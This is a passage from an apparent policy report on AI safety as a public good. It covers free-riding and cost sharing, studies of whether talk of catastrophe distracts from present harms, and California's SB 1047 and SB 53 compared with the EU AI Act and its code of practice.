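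The types also differ in how much free-riding to expect. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that people tend to fall less far short of the ideal amount of a public good when it depends on the weakest link than when it depends on the best shot. In the weakest-link case, anyone who contributes too little lowers their own protection too, whereas in the best-shot case everyone can wait for somebody else to make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in laboratory experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

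There are good reasons to doubt that safe deployment will largely happen on its own. In the experiments reported in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), groups had to reach a threshold of effort without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did the most damage when the result depended on the lowest contribution, because nobody could make up for a low one. Nobody knows how much care is enough for frontier AI either. Varian adds that when costs differ, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on whoever finds effort least worthwhile, so it falls as more parties join. A developer that carelessly releases a model may also suffer little of the harm itself, which would remove Hirshleifer's main reason for optimism.

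### Keeping safety knowledge private

A second developer can use a safety technique without making it less useful to the first. But if the first developer keeps the technique secret, it is a club good, like the subscription journal. Blomquist and colleagues deal with this by separating the good itself, a world at low risk from AI, from the means of producing it. Nobody can exclude a country from the lower risk, but companies and governments can exclude others from the research, which also needs scarce computing power and skilled staff.

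Companies and governments have several reasons not to share safety research. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, as they do with outside testers, and governments may not want to give a rival anything useful. Safety work can also make AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better methods of seeing how a model reaches its answers help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful one. This overlap also allows "safety-washing", in which developers present ordinary improvements in capability as safety work.

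The problem is smaller for some kinds of safety work, such as incident response plans, testing procedures and shutdown mechanisms, which reveal little about how to build a stronger model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had all sent people to the conference that led to the first version of that document.

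Companies might also supply safety because customers will pay for it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that developers will free-ride on one another's efforts to collect training data that makes models safer, but adds that this depends on how safety affects what consumers buy. A bank, for example, will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't leak account details. This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The 100 households that lost their rent money in the benefits office example weren't the vendor's customers, and the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack wouldn't be either.

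### Who defines safety and who pays

Everyone may benefit from safety without having any say in which risks count as tolerable. In Venice, scientists and governance experts drafted the statement during the first half of the meeting, then presented it to a group that included former heads of state. Gardels describes the scientists and experts as "disinterested" compared with the companies expanding AI for profit. Even if they are, a small group of experts can overlook what matters to a caseworker or a shop manager.

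Other groups defined the public good differently in the same year. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 included fairness and reliability alongside safety. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists that September, concentrated on shared scientific knowledge. A United Nations advisory body also wanted to strengthen poorer countries' ability to develop and govern AI. Blomquist and colleagues present these definitions without choosing between them. They also note that describing AI safety as a national security matter can attract money and attention but may narrow the risks that governments consider.

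Poor countries have rarely had much influence over such choices. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods described them in 2006 as "more takers than makers of the global agenda", because most lacked the staff and expertise to take part in negotiations. Blomquist and colleagues report a similar complaint about climate policy, that apparently neutral agreements have given powerful states control over weaker ones.

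The division of costs can also be unfair. Suppose that two rich states gain 4 each from the testing programme and eight poor ones gain 0.25 each. The total gain is still 10 and the programme still costs 6. If each state pays 0.6, every poor state has a net loss of 0.35 from a programme meant to benefit everyone. If each pays in proportion to its gain, the rich states pay 2.4 each and the poor ones 0.15 each, and all ten gain more than they pay.

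The UN's climate convention has a principle for cases like this, called common but differentiated responsibilities. All countries share responsibility for climate change, but richer countries, which have caused more of it, are supposed to do more about it. Developing countries had feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising. Blomquist and colleagues think these countries may have a similar fear about AI safety rules, which could delay technology they need while a few rich countries create most of the danger.

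The principle is hard to reconcile with the weakest-link problem, since laxer rules in some countries would leave everyone exposed. Rich countries could instead fund testing and monitoring in poor ones, so that all countries can meet the same safety standards. Few poor countries train frontier models, so strict rules on training would burden them little, but strict rules on using AI could burden them more.

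The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese report with a co-leader from Cambridge, also asks for equal access to AI and fair representation, under a system centred on the United Nations. It criticises states that use export controls to gain an advantage. Its long list of contributors includes Alibaba, Tencent and Lenovo but no trade union, so fair representation among countries needn't mean that workers are represented.

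Shared responsibility may also let leading developers and their governments escape blame for neglecting safety, a risk that Blomquist and colleagues put first among their cautions. These developers and governments have the power to act, so any fair division of the work would give them most of it.

### Funding, disclosure and binding rules

If markets supply too little safety, the usual remedy is for governments to pay for more. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a joint research project modelled on CERN, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. The project would suit research in which the most successful single effort determines the result. It could also draw safety researchers away from the companies developing frontier AI. To reduce that risk, the paper proposes letting researchers hold posts in both.

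The argument for disclosure is that sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a type of model and keeps it secret, other developers remain exposed or have to repeat the work. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities concealed an outbreak of SARS, a lung disease that then spread around the world within weeks. The international health rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. A duty to report AI incidents would address the same weakness, though governments might have to keep some details from the public to avoid helping attackers.

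Binding rules matter most where safety depends on the weakest link. According to Varian, making whoever could prevent a failure most cheaply pay for the damage can be enough when safety depends on total effort, but generally not when it depends on the weakest link. In that case, courts need to set a standard of due care and charge those who fall below it, so that everyone also knows what level to aim for.

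Who has to meet the standard also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules, perhaps because the creator leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for the creator and the specialist can improve both safety and performance. This is a mathematical model, not a study of real firms, but it counts against regulating only the retail chain's hiring software or only the AI model inside it.

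The public-good argument is that a company pays the full cost of safety but receives only part of the benefit, so even well-meaning companies will tend to do too little. This doesn't support leaving companies to regulate themselves, and anyone who uses the argument to defend purely voluntary commitments has to explain why companies would overcome that incentive.

There is some evidence that promises help. In *All It Takes Is One* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Carlsson and colleagues, non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach the threshold for success, especially when the outcome depended on the weakest link. The Seoul commitments might work similarly, by reassuring each company that the others will be careful. But everyone in such an experiment benefits if the group succeeds, whereas an AI company may profit from releasing a model early while other people bear the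 risk. The Seoul commitments also let each company choose its own risk threshold.

Government promises can be fragile too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of President Biden's 2023 order, which made developers share safety information until the next administration ended the requirement. That is a reason to legislate such duties, as California and the European Union have since done to some extent. Rules still have to be worth their cost. The ten states' testing programme, for example, would not be worth funding if it cost 12 instead of 6, even if its results were a public good.

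### Do present harms count?

Blomquist and colleagues include bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI safety should prevent, and much of the protection against these harms is a public good. If a university publishes a reliable way to detect hiring software that marks women down for career gaps, any number of employers and regulators can use it. If a government enforces the law against such software, every job applicant in the country benefits, including those who never hear of the case. Less fraud would benefit everyone in a similar way. Such protections are often national public goods rather than global ones, since enforcement in one country may do little for applicants in another.

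Other remedies don't fit the definition of a public good. If the retail chain compensates a woman it wrongly rejected, the money goes only to her. An hour a caseworker spends phoning one claimant can't be spent on the next. Bargaining rights raise a different difficulty because they shift power from managers to staff, whereas all ten states gained from sharing the cost of testing.

The calculation also leaves out rights. Suppose removing a bias from some software would cost 6 and be worth 5 to the minority it affects. Most people would say that the minority is entitled to equal treatment even though the cost exceeds the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that treating safety as a market failure can draw attention away from unequal access and from rights.

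The public-good argument therefore gives governments a reason to pay for protection against both catastrophe and many present harms, but no reason to put catastrophe first. Putting it first requires a further claim, for instance that a catastrophe would hurt far more people, that nobody could undo it, or that no country could protect itself alone. The Venice scientists argued that the danger is global, which is a good reason for countries to work together on catastrophic risks but not a reason for any of them to do less about discrimination at home.

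## Whether talk of catastrophe displaces concern about present harms, 2023 to 2025

If money and attention for AI policy are limited, a government that worries more about catastrophe may do less about discrimination or jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical catastrophes ahead of existing harms shifts resources and lawmakers' attention. Critics renewed this charge, usually called the distraction argument, in 2026. The argument is partly about what people care about and partly about what institutions do, and researchers have tested the first part much more thoroughly.

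Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. According to this argument, such talk diverts attention by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, turning public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find most of the links unsupported. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, contrary to the argument, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

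They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to prevent loss of control. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their case also rests partly on a lack of evidence for the links, which doesn't show that the links don't exist.

### Three experiments on public concern

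The best evidence about individuals comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

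Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might confuse likelihood with importance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

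The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
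| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values account for this.

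The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate risks rose slightly or barely changed. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after adjustment. The third experiment did not replicate this drop. Judging from that experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large drop in concern is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

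Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took "existential" literally, and it suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare harms that differ as much in severity as a biased decision and the end of humanity.

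Hoes was more cautious than the article's title when she discussed the results in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The article also tests the distraction argument with ratings, which allow people to give every risk a nine out of ten. The first two experiments included rankings, which force people to put one thing above another, but the article does not use them to test that argument.

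### Worry and attention

Research on climate change suggests that the difference between attention and worry matters. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat reduces their concern about old ones. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used Covid-19 to test this in the United States, Italy and China, drawing on surveys, Twitter posts and news coverage. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

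British evidence on worry supports the same conclusion. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that they had become less worried about climate change. Respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19.

Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, which does not seem to run out easily. The distraction argument is mostly about attention, which does seem to run out. The comparison with Covid-19 and climate change is inexact, since a pandemic is a far bigger shock than an open letter. Those are also separate subjects, whereas a reporter who starts covering AI because of extinction risk may go on to write about hiring software.

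### Newspapers and parliaments

Newspapers have limited space, so their coverage is a better test of attention than a survey. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article could count towards more than one kind of risk. Risks to society appeared in 50.6 per cent of articles, including 25.3 per cent on economic risks. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9 per cent, including 13.0 per cent on discrimination. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks.

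Catastrophe therefore did not dominate the news, but coverage of it might still have displaced coverage of other subjects. Allaham and colleagues pool the articles from the whole period, so one cannot tell from their figures whether coverage of discrimination fell after the open letters of 2023. They also sorted the articles with a language model and kept only the six categories it identified accurately enough, which did not include the concentration of power, one of the critics' main concerns.

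Two studies compare coverage before and after ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and that more of them mentioned "AI risks" without specifying them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. Of these, 31 discussed short-term risks such as bias, 11 discussed long-term or existential ones, and 32 discussed neither. Pieces on short-term risk increased more after ChatGPT came out, and no politician wrote one about long-term risk.

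The Swedish sample is small, and a single mathematician wrote four of the pieces on long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written an opinion piece in the sample, whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", although a colleague classified it. Still, if talk of extinction had been displacing concern about bias in Swedish opinion pages, short-term risk should have received less attention in 2023, but it received more.

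Parliamentary debates are closer to policy. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. Speeches mentioning AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 per cent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the two shares shows that speeches connecting AI with work roughly tripled as a proportion of all speeches, from 0.19 to 0.57 per cent.

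This counts against the idea that parliaments stopped talking about workers, but it doesn't test displacement, because Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about catastrophe. Their comparison also runs into 2026, after several governments had moved away from the language of safety, so some of the increase may have come from that change. A speech about work also does not necessarily express concern for workers. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8 per cent about regulating or restricting it, 20.6 per cent about training, and 2.3 per cent about compensating those who lose out.

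American states similarly emphasise AI's benefits over its risks. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined what state committees on AI said about different sectors. For government services, 83 per cent discussed benefits and 47 per cent discussed risks. For agriculture, none mentioned risks. In these debates, hope for growth and efficiency seems to compete with worker protection more than fear of extinction does.

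### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a late-2023 analysis that used five indicators to look for displacement. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about catastrophe than to their critics, but wanted to check a claim that both sides were making without evidence.

The author first looked at policy and found evidence that talk of catastrophe had not displaced concern about present harms. President Biden's executive order was broad, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and elections. The author considered the Bletchley summit's narrow agenda weak evidence of displacement.

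The paper also used Google searches to estimate how interest in 14 topics, including algorithmic bias and several AI ethics organisations, changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and those for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, by 0.4. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the paper acknowledged was false.

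The third indicator was Twitter followers. Critics such as Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained them faster during and after spring 2023. The fourth was grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year.

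The last was a comparison with environmentalism, to see whether concern about climate change had drawn attention away from problems such as air pollution. The author found no clear answer.

The grants are the most useful of these indicators, because a foundation that funds one organisation has less to give another. But the data cover only a few recipients and two foundations, and funders often take months to decide, so some of the 2023 money may reflect choices made before the open letters. The analysis also has no comparable total for work on catastrophe, so it cannot show whether the share going to present harms fell. A few months is also a short time for a government or foundation to change its priorities.

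The author came to think that the argument over whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms was itself a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would also agree about how much attention it deserved. This is only partly true, since two people could agree that AI might kill everyone and still want to know whether preventing it would take away the labour inspectorate's staff.

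### Complements and substitutes

There are good reasons to think that concern about AI catastrophe and concern about present harms often reinforce each other. Economists would call them complements, like printers and ink. The distraction argument assumes that they are substitutes, like butter and margarine, so that more concern about one means less about the other.

Talk of catastrophe may not displace concern about present harms, for two reasons. First, people who learn a new reason to fear a technology seldom worry less about its other dangers. In the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, catastrophe headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. Second, rules such as liability help both to prevent catastrophe and to reduce present harms, so campaigners for one may strengthen the case for the other.

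Narayanan co-wrote a reply to the May 2023 statement on extinction. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in April 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong to worry that talk of catastrophe would distract individuals from present harms, and that he had thought so for more than a year. He did not think events had borne out the separate worry about its effect on the coalitions that influence policy either. He argued that the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

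This is a significant concession from a leading critic, but the executive order could include almost everyone's concerns, whereas a ministry has a limited staff. Suppose a ministry has 20 officials working on AI, including ten on discrimination and jobs, and it moves six of those ten to model testing. All 20 may still consider discrimination very important, but only four now work on it or on jobs. If the ministry hires six new testers instead, nobody has to move. Public concern about catastrophe and present harms can therefore rise together, while work on one still displaces work on the other in a ministry whose budget doesn't grow.

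None of the studies above tracks staff or money inside a government in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Participants in that study read five headlines, which is very different from the years officials spend meeting lobbyists and advisers. The increases in speeches and grants are also hard to interpret, because ChatGPT drew attention to every aspect of AI, and present harms might have gained more without the talk of extinction.

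### Testing displacement among policymakers

A parliamentary research service that already planned to brief every legislator's office on AI could run a better experiment. It would randomly choose which briefing each office received first: one on catastrophic risk, one on present harms, or a general introduction that covered neither. Every office would eventually receive all three.

For three months, before the next round of briefings, researchers would count each office's written questions, amendments and requests for witnesses. They would also ask each office to divide ten committee hearings among a list of subjects, some unrelated to AI. Suppose offices given the general introduction gave three hearings to bias and jobs. If offices briefed on catastrophe gave those subjects two, the briefing would have displaced concern about present harms. If they gave them three but gave one fewer to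 transport, the time for catastrophe would have come from outside AI policy.

By a common rule of thumb, the experiment would need about 256 offices in each of three groups, or 768 in all, to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. The House of Commons has 650 members, so several parliaments would have to take part. Staff also talk to one another, which would reduce the difference between the groups and could hide a real effect.

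A single briefing is still not equivalent to years of lobbying. To study the longer period, researchers could return to the speeches Chueri and Törnberg analysed, mark those that mention catastrophe, and check whether parties that took up the subject went on to talk less about work than similar parties that did not. For ministries, they would need other records, such as yearly staff lists and budgets showing how many people worked on model testing, discrimination and employment, and where the new testers had come from.

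## Safety laws in California and the European Union, 2024 to 2026

Laws are a stricter test than surveys or newspaper coverage of whether the safety framing narrows policy, because legislators have to choose which duties to impose and on whom. California and the European Union both adopted rules for frontier models and worked on rules for automated decisions about jobs, so one can compare how the two kinds of rule fared.

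### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. SB 1047 would have put conditions on training and releasing a model, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the later bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

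| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
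| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Allowed once the developer has published its report on the model |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audits | The developer describes how far outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

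SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before training began. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists a new regulatory board. SB 53 has no such board, but it requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage the risks of using a model inside the company. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those internal risks. But developers set their own risk thresholds, so a developer could comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

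The penalties differ just as much. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing to train a model could have been fined $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a second. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. But SB 1047's penalties required actual harm or an imminent danger, while under SB 53 California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework even if nobody gets hurt.

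In his 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, and that the bill did not take into account "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. Advocates of system safety make much the same complaint about model testing. Yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also takes no account of where people use a model. It differs mainly in requiring less of developers, so the burden on them probably mattered more to Newsom than which models and uses the law covered. By the time he signed SB 53, he also had advice from a working group he had set up after the veto, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation in June 2025.

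### What opponents removed and who supported the result

The Assembly committee lists changes that legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers
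- removed contractors, including outside testers, from the protection for whistleblowers
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

One change made the law broader by halving its threshold for a catastrophe. An earlier version, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required more than 100 deaths.

This is good evidence of lobbying, although the list doesn't show which company or trade association obtained each change. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. Anthropic backed SB 53 more firmly. It wrote that the bill "would formalize practices" that it and other frontier developers already followed, and contrasted this with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the law, also describe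 safety frameworks as an existing industry practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay had warned about this kind of rule.

Anthropic also argued for turning existing practice into law because competition could otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. A legal minimum would at least stop a developer from quietly abandoning its promises, as it could under the voluntary commitments made in Seoul.

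The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also complained that a threshold based on revenue would miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's working group had raised the same problem.

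The California Federation of Labor Unions and the state branch of the service workers' union SEIU supported SB 53, alongside the Future of Life Institute and other groups concerned with catastrophe. The law gives unions three of the 14 seats on a consortium that will plan a public computing cluster for AI research, if the state funds it. Unions have a much smaller role in the safety rules. When the state's Department of Technology reviews which developers the law should cover, it must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, but not those of workers.

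### California's other AI bills

SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes several that go further than requiring disclosure. One bars companies from using shared pricing software to restrain trade. Another stops a business from escaping liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims of deepfake pornography can claim higher damages, and the companion chatbot law lets people sue. Uber and Lyft drivers won the right to unionise, in a deal that also reduced the insurance the companies must carry.

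A broader bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", did not become law. It would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants when they used software to make such decisions, and barred them from disciplining or firing anyone based only on its output. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17 (California Senate, *SB 7*, 2025).

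Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern of the bill's author but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use "even the most innocuous tools". He thought the bill might take away a useful way to reward good employees, and he expected rules from the state's privacy agency to address part of the problem. The National Law Review noted that California had already finalised two sets of AI regulations that year. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for listening to a "broad, diverse coalition" of opponents.

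None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk. Newsom accepted that the harm was real but disputed the remedy. If the safety frame had caused the veto, one might expect him to have argued that SB 53 had dealt with AI's main dangers, or that decisions about staff were not a safety matter.

Newsom gave similar reasons for other vetoes. SB 771 would have made social media platforms liable for fines when their algorithms delivered content that violated civil rights laws. In his veto message, he called the bill "premature" because he thought the state should first find out whether existing laws were adequate (California Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025). He could have vetoed SB 53 by the same reasoning, since nobody had yet shown that existing law was inadequate for catastrophes that had not happened. Unlike SB 771, however, SB 53 mainly required developers to publish documents.

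AB 1064 would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. In the California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), Newsom objected that this might amount to a total ban for minors, and pointed to the milder chatbot law he had just signed. In this case a weaker safety law helped displace a stronger one, although both concerned children rather than catastrophic risk.

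A wider bill, AB 1018, never reached Newsom. It would have required businesses and public agencies to tell people when automated systems made important decisions about their jobs, housing or education. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill's author postponed it to 2026 to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

Legislators returned to automated management in 2026 with SB 947, which the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* calls the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, the bill would again bar employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and would require a human to corroborate any such decision based mainly on one. Industry Insider reported that the legislature also passed SB 951, on disclosing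 mass layoffs caused by AI. Whatever the governor decided, the two votes show that legislators were still interested in AI at work after passing a frontier safety law.

### Product safety and rights in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both safety and rights. It follows the method of European product regulation, under which manufacturers check a product against set requirements before selling it. The Act applies this method to AI that serves a safety function in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and to "high-risk" uses that can damage people's rights, including hiring, education, credit and policing. In both cases, providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

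The Act would class the retail chain's hiring software as high-risk because of what the chain uses it for, however small the model inside it. The vendor would have to look for the bias against women with career gaps and correct it, and the chain would have to tell applicants that it was using the software. The Act therefore covers much of what critics say a safety frame leaves out, though it doesn't give workers a right to bargain over the software. Its method also has a practical weakness, because somebody has to turn a right such as equal treatment into technical standards that a vendor can check its software against.

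The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The regulator can also consider other criteria, such as whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

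### The code of practice and the ranking of risks

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to show how companies could meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign, but the law requires them to meet the duties either way. Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley session on society, each led part of the work.

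The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it adopts a safety framework, tests each model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the Commission's AI Office a report. It must also track serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Companies still set their own risk thresholds, as they do under SB 53, but they must give the regulator a much fuller explanation.

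Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional.

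Both sides could appeal to the Act's definition of systemic risk. It is based partly on effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which supports the critics. But it also limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and biased hiring is not specific to them. On that reading, discrimination belongs under the rules for high-risk uses. The final code is a compromise that requires companies to consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but automatically counts only the four named ones.

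Of the texts considered here, the code most strongly supports the claim that a safety framing narrows policy, because successive drafts moved discrimination down the ranking of risks while keeping weapons and loss of control at the top. The defence of that ranking also depended on the high-risk rules taking effect to protect people from discrimination.

Most leading Western developers signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign any of it, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting especially to the copyright provisions. xAI's choice fits the suspicion that companies find safety rules easier to accept than rules protecting other people's rights, but Meta's refusal does not, since Meta rejected the safety chapter too.

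### The delay to the high-risk rules

In July 2025 executives of several dozen European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission proposed changes that November. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

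| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The AI Office's full enforcement role over those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
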